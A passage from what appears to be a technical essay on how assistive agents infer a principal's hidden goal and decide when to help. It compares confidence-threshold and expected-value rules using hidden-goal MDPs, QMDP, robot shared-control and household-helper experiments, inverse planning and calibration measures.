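The user may not agree with those ratios, since she may have chosen 0.9 because 90% sounded safe. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that thresholds calculated from the original medical model often seem implausibly different from those physicians use. They suggest that people may not follow expected-utility theory, that analysts may have misapplied the model, or that the model may omit how patients weigh harms against benefits. So if a user's chosen threshold differs from the calculated one, either may be wrong. Showing her the implied ratio at least gives her something concrete to accept or reject.

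The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the stakes. At *p* = 0.88, opening the calendar and sending a refusal both pass their thresholds, so either is better than doing nothing. Choosing between them requires the payoffs, which give an expected value of 0.04 for the calendar and 0.16 for the refusal.

### Sequences of decisions

An assistant that does nothing now can still act later, with better evidence, but all these calculations leave that option out. At *p* = 0.9, sending a refusal now has an expected value of 0.8. If the principal's next few words would show whether she wants to decline, waiting for them and sending the refusal only if she does could be worth nearly 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. To compare these options properly, the assistant has to plan a sequence of decisions.

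The usual starting point is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, adapt it to assistants by hiding the principal's goal. Their hidden-goal Markov decision process consists of:

- a set of world states, which the assistant can see, and a finite set of goals, which it cannot;
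- the actions open to the principal and those open to the assistant, normally including doing nothing;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state, the goal and the action;
- a reward for each action, measured from the principal's point of view;
- the principal's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal;
- the probabilities of the starting states and goals.

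The principal has a goal that stays fixed throughout each episode. She and the assistant take turns acting. Her actions give the assistant evidence about the goal, but her policy need not be good. The assistant has to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward, given everything it has seen so far.

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Fern and colleagues therefore describe the assistant as facing one of several such processes, one for each goal, without knowing which.

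Finding the best policy is extremely hard in general. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and no known method solves all cases of one quickly.

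The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. The principal secretly picks one condition as her goal, and then she and the assistant take turns setting the variables. She sets hers at random, and the assistant earns a reward if her condition holds at the end. The assistant can guarantee that reward only if it has a way of setting its variables that satisfies every condition, however she sets hers. Deciding whether such a way exists is known to be PSPACE-complete.

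In this construction, the principal's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since real principals usually reveal their goals by working towards them. The theorem rules out a fast method that is optimal for every possible principal, but it does not rule out methods that work well for ordinary ones.

### When unhelpful help costs nothing

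Wrong guesses matter much less when the principal can ignore unhelpful actions without extra effort. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) give two examples in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. An assistant can open doors for someone walking through a building, and if it opens the wrong one, the person can still use another. It can also suggest folders for saving a file, which saves a few clicks when a suggestion is right and adds no work when it is wrong.

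They call this a helper-action process. Each of the principal's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to use. If the assistant takes the helper action first and the matching action suits her goal, she accepts the help and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise she carries on as if the assistant had done nothing.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if chance affects how the world changes. But a simple *myopic* policy, which considers only the next step, comes close to the best. At each step, the assistant rules out every goal inconsistent with what the principal has done and takes the helper action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities.

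The myopic policy can choose an action that doesn't help with the most probable goal. Suppose one goal has a probability of 40% and requires the north door, while two others have 30% each and require the east door. The policy opens the east door because it has a 60% chance of being useful.

Fern and Tadepalli measure the policy by its *regret*, the reward it misses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Here that is the number of times the principal doesn't accept the help. The expected regret is never more than the *entropy* of the prior, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start:

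$$H = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

With 16 equally probable goals, the entropy is 4. The assistant can therefore expect at most four misses, even in an episode of a thousand steps.

The proof shows that each miss, where the principal turns down the help, removes at least half of the remaining probability. After a miss, the assistant can rule out every goal that the help suited. If those goals had at least half of the remaining probability, no more than half is left. If they had less than half, whatever she did instead also suits less than half, because the assistant had chosen the most widely suitable action. The true goal is never ruled out, so if its prior probability is 1/16, the assistant can miss at most four times. Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy.

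No policy can do much better in every case. Fern and Tadepalli construct an example with equally probable goals in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half the entropy. Fern and colleagues prove that the myopic policy is optimal if the principal has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal.

The result assumes that principals always recognise useful help. If a principal overlooks an open door that suits her, the assistant rules out her true goal and never reconsiders it. A real assistant would have to lower that goal's probability instead of eliminating it, and the halving argument would then no longer apply without changes.

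It also depends on mistakes being harmless. The theorem limits the number of misses, so a small fixed loss for each one would add only a limited amount to the total. The principal can tolerate four unwanted calendar windows, but not four wrong refusals, because she may lose her place at the meeting after the first.

### Averaging the cost of each goal

When the wrong help can do harm, designers need another way to approximate the best policy. A common one, usually called QMDP, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). Javdani and colleagues use it for robot arms and also call it hindsight optimization, although *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) treats the two as slightly different methods.

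Let $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ be the *cost-to-go* from state *x*, which is the total cost still to come if the goal is *g* and the assistant follows policy π. Since the assistant doesn't know the goal, it needs a single policy with the lowest average cost:

$$V^*(b) = \min_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\,V_g^{\pi}(x)$$

Here *b* is the posterior over the goals. The policy can depend on new evidence, but it must be the same for any two goals until the evidence distinguishes them. This constraint makes the policy hard to calculate.

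The approximation swaps the minimum and the average:

$$\hat V(b) = \sum_g b(g)\,\min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x)$$

Now each goal has its own best policy, as if the assistant would know which goal it was dealing with. The assistant can calculate these costs separately, and each is an ordinary planning problem. To choose its next action, it averages the cost of taking action *a* now and continuing in the best way for each goal:

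$$\hat Q(b,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a)$$

The assistant then takes the action with the lowest average cost-to-go across the possible goals. This is the expected-value rule with cost-to-go in place of immediate payoffs. A threshold assistant would use only $Q_{\hat g}$, the costs for the most probable goal.

Using a separate policy for each goal never costs more on average than using one policy for all of them, so the approximation underestimates the true cost, or overestimates the true value if the designer works with rewards. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the approximation is still more accurate than assuming the goal is already known, because the assistant must choose one action before the uncertainty disappears.

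Because the method assumes that the uncertainty disappears after one step, it also assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose a robot hand is between two cups, and the user is equally likely to want either. Finishing the task carries a penalty of 10 with the right help, 20 without help and 30 with the wrong help. The user's steering will reveal which cup she wants in time to be useful only if the robot first moves the hand to a spot where the two paths diverge, which adds a penalty of 1.

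| Robot's next action | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 20 |
| Move to where the paths diverge | 11 | 11 |
| Reach for one cup | 20 | 20 |

The approximation assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step, whatever it does now. The robot therefore sees no benefit in incurring a cost of 1 to find out, and it waits. At the next step it still doesn't know the goal, so it makes the same calculation and waits again. The user completes the task alone at a cost of 20, when the robot could have reduced the total to 11.

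Fern and colleagues observe the same tendency in their version. When the goal is very uncertain, the assistant often prefers to do nothing because that doesn't get in the way. They also test a variant that estimates each cost by assuming the assistant acts once and the principal then finishes alone. This makes waiting less attractive, because no later help will make up for it, but information still has no value.

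For many assistants this weakness may not matter much. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) criticises the approximation because any reduction in uncertainty is incidental. Javdani and colleagues accept this but argue that incidental information is usually enough in shared control, where the user is constantly steering. Every correction she makes shifts the probabilities towards her goal, so the robot doesn't have to move her hand somewhere unhelpful to learn more. The method is also fast enough to update the robot's action 50 times a second.

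Fern and colleagues found only a modest benefit from looking further ahead. In simulations of the door-opening task, searching three steps ahead raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. That task suits the approximation especially well, because the walker reveals more of her route with every move and opening a wrong door doesn't hinder her. An email assistant gets less evidence if the principal opens an invitation and then types nothing, but the approximation would still lead it to expect a clear answer at the next step.

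## Experiments that compare the two rules

Early work in robotics comes closest to testing the two rules directly. Javdani and colleagues ran one study in 2015 and two more in 2017. In all three, people worked with one robot that averaged costs over every possible goal, using the approximation just described, and another that predicted a single goal before helping. The averaging robot was faster in two studies and slower in the third. People did not always prefer it. The robots also differed in many other ways, so the gains may not come from the rule alone.

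### Grasping an object

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with the averaging robot and once with a blending robot, which mixed its own movement into the user's. Half used the blending robot first. Both robots used the same method to estimate the probability of each goal.

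People finished faster with the averaging robot than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equivalent. The advantage was greatest on the trials that took longest with blending.

The participants noticed that they were faster with the averaging robot, but they felt more in control with the blending robot (p = 0.007). They also leaned towards blending overall, with a mean preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (averaging), although with only ten people this was not statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

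The joystick recordings suggest a reason for the split. Some people who preferred the averaging robot let it control most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the averaging robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal. The user's input would still have opposed it at times, so better inference would not have removed the conflict. The robot was penalized for distance from the object and for departing from the user's command, and this user apparently wanted to take another route. The user still finished faster with the averaging robot than with blending.

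The study used the same goal predictor for both robots but changed more than the decision rule. The blending robot measured its confidence with the distance formula given earlier, so how much it helped depended on how near the hand was to an object, not on how probable the goal was. It could give little help even when the user's goal was already obvious. A threshold on the posterior might have brought help much sooner. The averaging robot also took the user's command into account when choosing its own movement, which the blending robot did not. The experiment shows that one complete system beat another, but not how much a better measure of confidence would have narrowed the gap.

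### Spearing a bite of food

The feeding study was larger and had a harder task. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed results from 22. Each participant used a joystick to position a fork, held by a robot arm, above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to press a button to switch between three modes.

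Each participant did five trials with each of four methods: steering alone, blending, averaging and full autonomy. Under full autonomy, the robot chose the bite. With the other methods, participants said aloud which bite they wanted, so the researchers could check whether they got it.

| Measure | Averaging compared with blending | Blending compared with steering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Success in spearing the chosen bite | Higher (p = 0.0498) | No significant difference |
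| Time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Mode switches | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Joystick movement | Less (p < 0.001) | Less (p < 0.05) |
| Feeling of control | Weaker (p < 0.001) | Weaker (p = 0.002) |
| Preference ranking | Higher (p = 0.006) | No significant difference |

The difference in success is weak evidence, since its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences in time and effort are much clearer.

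Blending had little effect here because it started late. The blending robot helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. Users of the averaging robot had the fork in position after an average of 18.5 seconds, before the blending robot would normally have begun to help.

The late start mattered in the feeding study because users had to turn the fork downwards first, which meant switching modes repeatedly. In the grasping study, the hand needed turning only near the end, when the blending robot was already helping. One participant in the feeding study said of the blending robot that "most of the hard work was done by me". With the averaging robot, 8 of the 22 users never switched modes. This probably explains why people preferred averaging in this study, even though they still felt less in control with it.

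The distance formula governed blending in this study too, so the robot could not become confident until the fork was close to the food. The figure of 29.4 seconds reflects the delay from that wait, not how long the user's goal remained uncertain. An assistant that waited for a probability of, say, 60% might have started earlier or later.

Averaging over goals did not protect users from errors in the robot's list of goals. When the bite position measured by the robot's camera was slightly off, the averaging robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such struggles and reduce its assistance.

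Full autonomy was the fastest method, but participants showed a nonsignificant preference for steering the arm themselves. One explained that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

### Working beside a robot

In the third study, the robot had its own task. A person and a robot stood on opposite sides of a table with four boxes on it. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped each one. They could not work on the same box at once, so the robot had to infer which box the person would choose and avoid it.

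This time, once the threshold robot was 50% confident of the person's next box, it chose a different box and stamped it. The averaging robot kept updating its probabilities and moved towards boxes that the person was unlikely to need. A third robot followed a fixed order, chosen at random. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and excluded two who did not follow the instructions.

| | Averaging | Threshold | Fixed order |
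|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Robot's time to finish | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Total time | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |

The averaging robot's hand was never within 8 centimetres of the person's, while the threshold robot's was that close 0.44% of the time (p = 0.027). People spent 0.46 seconds idle with the averaging robot and 1.62 seconds with the fixed-order robot (p = 0.048). According to the paper's abstract, people also idled less than with predict-then-act methods, but idle time did not differ significantly between the averaging and threshold robots.

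The averaging robot was significantly slower overall than the other two. It could change its target at any moment, so it had to replan continually and used a simple movement rule that it could recalculate quickly. The other robots settled on a target and then used a more sophisticated motion planner to reach it. People usually finished their ribbons before the robot finished stamping, so the robot's speed largely determined the total time. A better planner might remove this disadvantage.

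The collisions aren't clear evidence against thresholds either. The threshold robot stopped monitoring the person's goal once it had chosen a box, so it carried on even if the person then reached for the same box. A confidence-threshold rule would allow a robot to check the posterior at every step and withdraw when its confidence fell, which might have prevented some of the eight collisions.

Participants' ratings depended on whether a collision had happened, not on which method the robot used. Someone who had a collision-free trial with the fixed-order robot had no reason to rate it lower, although that robot did nothing to avoid people.

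### Choosing subgoals in a household

Later experiments moved from robot arms to helpers that choose between many tasks. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated apartments. It watches someone start a chore, such as setting a table, but doesn't know which objects the person needs, how many, or where they go.

A neural network proposes 20 possible goals. For each one, the helper predicts what the person would do next, and it discards the goal if the person does something else. It then gives each possible subgoal *e*, such as putting a plate on the kitchen table, a value:

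$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max(L_M - L_H,\,0) - L_H - w\,D$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining proposals in which the subgoal appears. $L_M$ is the number of steps before the person would reach it alone, and $L_H$ is the number the helper would need. $D$ is the disorder the helper would add relative to the apartment's initial state, and $w$ is its weight. The helper pursues the subgoal with the highest value.

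Suppose the person would take 40 steps to fetch a plate and the helper would take 10. Ignoring the disorder, fetching the plate is worth 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14 if it is 80% likely to be needed, and −1 if it is 30% likely. The break-even probability is one in three. A subgoal that already holds needs no steps and has a value of zero, so the helper can do nothing by choosing it.

This is an expected-value rule, and it lets the helper hedge between possible goals, which it could not do if it acted on a single guess. In one example, the helper was fairly sure that the person needed two more plates but did not know which table they were for, so it handed the plates to the person instead of guessing.

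Puig and colleagues tested their helper on 100 chores in apartments that it had not seen in training. It gave a larger speedup than every baseline. One baseline used a point estimate without a threshold, planning for the network's most probable goal however improbable that goal was. It also lacked the check against the person's actions, so the comparison changed both the rule and the inference.

Another baseline comes closer to isolating the rule. It used the same inference as the full system, made a plan for each proposed goal and took the first action that most of the plans shared. This vote accounts for several goals but not for how much each action would help. If six plans begin by fetching a fork that saves two steps and five begin by fetching a plate that saves thirty, the vote selects the fork. The full system's better results are therefore some evidence for weighing payoffs as well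 as probabilities, although the full system could also choose intermediate steps, such as handing over an object, that the voting planner did not consider. The comparison also does not test a confidence threshold.

The advantage over the most-probable-goal planner grew when the researchers trained the network on 300 chores instead of 6,000. A system that considers several goals should lose less performance when its best guess gets worse, but the check against the person's actions would also become more useful.

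In another test, ten people controlled the character doing the chores. The full system again did better than the most-probable-goal planner, which did better than a helper with a randomly chosen goal. The full system's speedup with these people did not differ significantly from its speedup with a simulated person.

### When a threshold helper cannot change its mind

In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared an expected-value helper with one they described as using a threshold. The setting is a grid of rooms with locked doors and coloured keys. A simulated actor heads for one of several rooms, and the helper can fetch keys and open doors to shorten the actor's route.

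For every available task, one helper calculates how many steps the actor would save under each goal, then averages these savings, weighted by each goal's probability. The threshold helper treats all goals as equally likely until one of them passes the threshold. It then acts as if that goal were certain and never reconsiders.

The table gives the average number of steps each helper saved.

| Possible goals | Steps without help | Saved by the expected-value helper | Saved by the threshold helper |
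|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 43.3 | 15.9 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 41.2 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

With two goals, the helpers performed about equally well, though the threshold helper shortened the route in 77% of cases and the expected-value helper in 70%. With more goals, the expected-value helper did better. This fits the earlier result that the two rules can coincide when there are only two hypotheses, but the experiment doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference.

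The threshold was only five percentage points above an even split, so the helper committed at 55% with two goals and at about 22% with six. At 22%, the chosen goal was still much more likely to be wrong than right. Shen and colleagues give an example in which the actor's route to a distant room passes close to another possible destination. The nearer room looks more likely for a while, and the helper commits to it permanently. A higher threshold, or permission to reconsider, could have prevented that mistake. The two helpers also updated their beliefs differently, so the comparison varied both the inference and the rule.

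Another baseline, which is more informative about commitment, chose tasks by expected savings but treated every goal as equally likely throughout, so it learned nothing from the actor's behaviour. Shen and colleagues compared it with the others using an actor that sometimes took random actions.

| Share of random actions | Expected-value helper | Equal-probability helper | Threshold helper |
|---|---|---|---|
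| 0% | 40.8 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| 20% | 50.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| 30% | 57.7 | 60.1 | 69.3 |
| 40% | 65.4 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| 50% | 76.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

These figures are the number of steps the actor needed, so lower is better. The threshold helper did better than the helper that learned nothing when the actor behaved predictably, but clearly worse when 20%, 30% or 50% of the actor's actions were random. A helper that commits to a goal on misleading evidence can therefore be less useful than one that ignores the evidence and looks for tasks that suit many goals.

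In the 40% row, however, the threshold helper did best, although the paper's text says the expected-value helper did best at every noise level. The actor also needed fewer steps with the threshold helper at 40% than at 30%, which is odd and suggests that the averages are unstable.

None of these results shows how well either helper judges when not to intervene. The expected-value helper drops a task that offers no benefit, but it ignores its own effort, and its payoffs include no penalty for distracting anyone. In this grid, a wrong guess mostly wastes the helper's time.

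### Changing the inference and keeping the planner

An expected-value planner depends on accurate probabilities. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose several goals and assign a probability to each. They rewarded a model when its proposed goals made the observed actions likely, so the training needed no record of what people wanted.

The household tests used the same chores as NOPA and the same planner for every model, so only the inference varied. Help from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, sped up people's tasks by 2.3% before training and 19.1% after. The much larger Gemini-3-Flash reached 17.7% without special training, and GPT-5.2 reached 9.4%. In a study with 12 people, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained small model and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash, but the difference was not significant.

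Zhang and colleagues also compared a point estimate with a full set of probabilities. When the small model produced only its single most likely goal, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, a loss they attribute to committing to a goal too early. The single-goal version also had no threshold, so it could not wait when the evidence was weak. The test therefore shows the loss from always acting on the best guess, and a threshold might have recovered some of it.

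Averaging over several goals was not enough by itself. The training also included a reward for spreading probability across goals, which discouraged the model from becoming certain too early. Without that reward, the speedup was only 5.2%, about half the single-goal version's. The planner was the same in both cases. If the probabilities are badly overconfident, an expected-value planner can do worse than one that receives a single guess.

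Continual updating can also cause problems. In a separate grid task, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their predicted goals kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and failed to pick anything up before the task ended. A helper that committed to one goal for a few steps would at least have reached a location. The trained models achieved speedups of 23% to 24.5% on this task, but their prompt, unlike the others', included the hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

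### Changing only the threshold

None of these experiments gives both rules the same posterior and the same set of actions. One test in *PRISM* comes closer because it appears to vary only the threshold.

Fu and colleagues designed the system to decide when to offer unrequested help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. It estimates the probability that the user needs help, $p_{need}$, and the probability that the user would accept an offer, $p_{accept}$. It makes the offer when

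$$p_{accept} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{need}\,C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of failing to help.

The formula sets the threshold at the probability of acceptance where speaking and staying silent have the same expected loss. Speaking incurs a loss of $C_{FA}$ if the user rejects the offer, which has a probability of $1 - p_{accept}$. Staying silent incurs a loss of $C_{FN}$ if the user needed help and would have accepted it, which has a probability of $p_{need} \times p_{accept}$ if need and acceptance are independent. When $C_{FA}$ and $C_{FN}$ are equal, the system requires a 50% chance of acceptance if the user certainly needs help, and an 80% chance if the probability of need is 25%.

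This is the break-even probability from the expected-value rule, with a benefit that shrinks as need becomes less likely. But need and acceptance are rarely independent. Suppose that 60% of people need help, and that everyone who needs it accepts it and nobody else does, so the probability of acceptance is also 60%. With each loss set at 1, the expected loss is 0.4 for speaking and 0.6 for silence, so the system should speak. But the formula requires a 62.5% chance of acceptance, so the system stays silent. The formula counts the doubt about need twice, which is the mistake described earlier for treatment thresholds.

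When $p_{accept}$ is close to the threshold, the system runs a slower round of reasoning before it decides. This limits the slower reasoning to cases where it could change the decision.

On 233 test clips, 23% of the system's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent trained for the same benchmark. The new threshold does not explain all of this difference, because the two systems also differed in their underlying models and training. The newer model, Qwen3-8B, had an unwanted share of only 27% before Fu and colleagues trained it. Its main weakness at that stage was that it detected only 74% of the occasions that called for help, compared with 99% for the finished system.

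The narrower test compared three ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold | Occasions for help caught | Offers that were unwanted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4% | 28.2% | 80.7% |
| Calculated from the two costs | 38.5% | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| Calculated from the costs and $p_{need}$ | 72.4% | 31.7% | 70.3% |

The F1 score combines the share of occasions caught with the share of offers that were wanted. On all three measures, the fixed threshold beat both thresholds that Fu and colleagues derived from costs. They attribute this to poor calibration of $p_{need}$.

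That explanation doesn't apply to the middle row, because a threshold calculated only from the two costs doesn't use $p_{need}$. Like 0.5, it is a constant cut-off for $p_{accept}$. It was presumably higher than 0.5, because it caught far fewer occasions. A higher cut-off should leave only the offers that users are most likely to accept, so the unwanted share should fall, but it rose from 28% to 40%. Either the offers with the highest estimated chance of acceptance were not the most welcome ones, or something besides the threshold changed. In both cases, we learn more from the test about the probabilities than about the value of deriving a threshold from costs.

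## Inferring probabilities over goals and checking their calibration

Both rules need probabilities for the principal's possible goals, and the household experiments showed that bad probabilities can cancel the advantage of a better rule. Many assistants get these probabilities from *inverse planning*, which works back from the principal's actions to the goals that would make them sensible.

### From actions to goals

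For every possible goal, the assistant calculates what each action open to the principal would cost her, including everything she would still have to do afterwards. It then assumes that she is less likely to take an action the more it costs:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $s$ is her current situation, $a$ is the action she took, $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total cost of taking it and then completing goal $g$, and the sum covers every action she could have taken. β describes how reliably she picks the lowest-cost action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always picks the lowest-cost action. The assistant uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

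Suppose a principal is walking to either the library or the laboratory, and both are equally likely at the start. At each of two junctions, turning left shortens her walk by 2 units if she is going to the library, and turning right shortens it by 2 units if she is going to the laboratory. She turns left both times.

| β | Probability of the library after one turn | After two turns |
|---|---|---|
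| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.97% |

The same two turns make the library 88% likely if β is 0.5 and 98% likely if β is 1. The assistant can observe neither β nor the goal, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with a range of possible β values and update the probabilities of those values along with those of the goals.

Javdani and colleagues take the exponential formula from Brian Ziebart, who derived it by minimising the worst-case error of the predictions. The formula is a cautious default, not a finding about how people behave. They also wrote the cost function by hand. It assigns each step a constant cost when the robot hand is far from an object and a lower cost when it is close. So if a user keeps the hand near a cup, the estimated probability that the cup is her goal rises, even if she has stopped there for another reason.

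What a principal doesn't do can also be evidence of their goal. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; the model dates from the late 1990s) describes a space station operator who opens a panel and starts a generator. Both steps could be part of a plan to increase the power supply or a plan to raise the oxygen level, and each plan has a probability of 0.64. (The two add up to more than 1 because the operator may be pursuing both.) The oxygen plan also requires starting the oxygen generator. As the operator does two other things instead, the probability of the oxygen plan falls to 0.48 and then 0.31, while that of the power plan rises to 0.74 and then 0.83.

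### Adding what the principal says

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) is the assistant that worked out which red key its principal meant. It models the principal as making a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carrying out her own part, and sometimes saying part of the plan aloud.

This gives her words a likelihood too. For each goal, CLIPS computes the joint plan and picks out the important steps, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door. It lists the commands that could be made from a few of those steps, and a language model estimates how probable her exact words are given each command, without having to infer the goal. CLIPS then averages over the commands and multiplies the result by the likelihood of her actions.

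Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the principal wanted one of four gems. The table shows the average probability assigned to the right gem.

| Source of the probabilities | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS, using actions and words | 0.74 |
| Human participants | 0.67 |
| CLIPS, using words only | 0.55 |
| CLIPS, using actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

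An even guess would score 0.25. A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles did not contain enough information to distinguish the goals. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, received only the last frame of the animation that people watched, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

These averages don't show whether the probabilities are calibrated. An assistant could score 0.74 by being right most of the time, even if it was far too confident when it was wrong.

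### Why the assistant must ignore its own actions

Suppose the assistant opens the calendar beside the principal's draft. An open calendar usually means someone wants to check a date. If the assistant applied that reasoning to a window it had opened itself, it would become more confident that she wants to postpone, even though she has done nothing. Scrolling through the calendar or closing it would be evidence about her goal, because she would be the one acting.

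Shared control is especially prone to this error because the user and the robot move the same hand. Javdani and colleagues describe a common shortcut that infers the goal from where the hand started and where it is now. This works if the user did all the moving, but if the robot helped, part of the movement came from its own guess about the goal. Moving towards the cup then makes the cup seem more probable, so the robot moves further towards it. They avoid this by calculating the likelihood of each joystick input separately. If the user lets go of the joystick, their robot keeps moving but its probabilities stay the same.

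An assistant can also infer the wrong goal because of its own inaction. The joint plan in CLIPS includes steps for the assistant. If the assistant has stood still so far and counts that as part of the plan, it will infer that the principal has a goal she needs no help with, and it will keep standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevent this with Judea Pearl's *do-operator*, which marks an action as imposed from outside the model, so that it reveals nothing about the causes that would normally produce it. Leaving out the terms for language, the posterior is

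$$P(g \mid a^h, \text{do}(a^r)) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a_t^h \mid s_t, g)$$

where $a^h$ stands for the principal's actions and $a^r$ for the assistant's. Only the principal's actions have a likelihood in the product. The assistant's actions still affect the situation $s_t$ in which she makes her next choice.

Goldman and colleagues give an example in which a principal takes a step that belongs to two plans, each of which then has a probability of 0.67. If she then takes a second step that belongs only to the first plan, that plan becomes certain and the other falls to 0.33. If the assistant takes the second step for her, both plans stay at 0.67. The assistant's step still makes the next part of the first plan possible, and if she goes on to that part, the assistant can count that as evidence.

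### What calibration measures

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and the usual measure of how far an assistant falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the assistant's guesses into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of guesses:

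$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose an assistant makes 60 guesses at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Well-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily useful. If 30% of invitations end in a refusal, an assistant that always puts the probability of declining at 30% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which invitations are more likely to be declined. It lacks *resolution*, which measures how much the actual frequencies vary between groups of cases with different forecasts. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, use both measures to study how people judge whether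 blood cells are cancerous. Half of the cells in their test were cancerous, so answering "50%" every time would have given perfect calibration and zero resolution.

### What each rule needs

The confidence-threshold rule depends only on whether the probability of the top goal is above τ. With τ at 0.875, an assistant that states 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.92 still makes the right choice. If its errors are consistent, so that "95%" always means 80%, the designer can raise τ instead of correcting the probabilities.

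But an unnoticed error of that size does serious harm. In the meeting example, sending a refusal has an expected value of 32*p* − 28, where *p* is the probability that the principal wants to decline. At the stated 0.95, sending appears to be worth +2.4, and both rules would send the refusal. At the true figure of 0.80, sending is worth −2.4.

The expected-value rule also needs correct probabilities for the less likely goals. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the assistant estimates it correctly. If postponing and accepting split the remainder 60:40, as the assistant believes, sending the refusal has an expected value of +0.8. If the true split is 10:90, the expected value is −0.2, because a wrong refusal does the most harm when the goal is to accept. An ECE calculated from top guesses would not detect this error.

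An evaluator of an expected-value assistant should therefore check calibration for every goal, including the improbable ones. Moving one percentage point of probability from declining to accepting reduces the value of a refusal by 0.44. But small probabilities are the hardest to check. If the assistant gives accepting a 4% probability, the principal should turn out to have wanted to accept in only about four of a hundred such cases, and finding two or seven would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

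### Errors that cross the threshold

Calibration errors matter when they change what the assistant does. For a single intervention with a break-even probability *t*, Hegeman and colleagues give the value of a set of calibrated forecasts as

$$V_t = \sum_k w_k \max(0,\; q_k - t)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases that receive forecast *k*, and $q_k$ is how often the event then happens. Multiplying by *B* + *C*, the gain from wanted help plus the loss from unwanted help, converts this into the payoffs used earlier. A forecast below *t* adds nothing because the assistant does not act on it.

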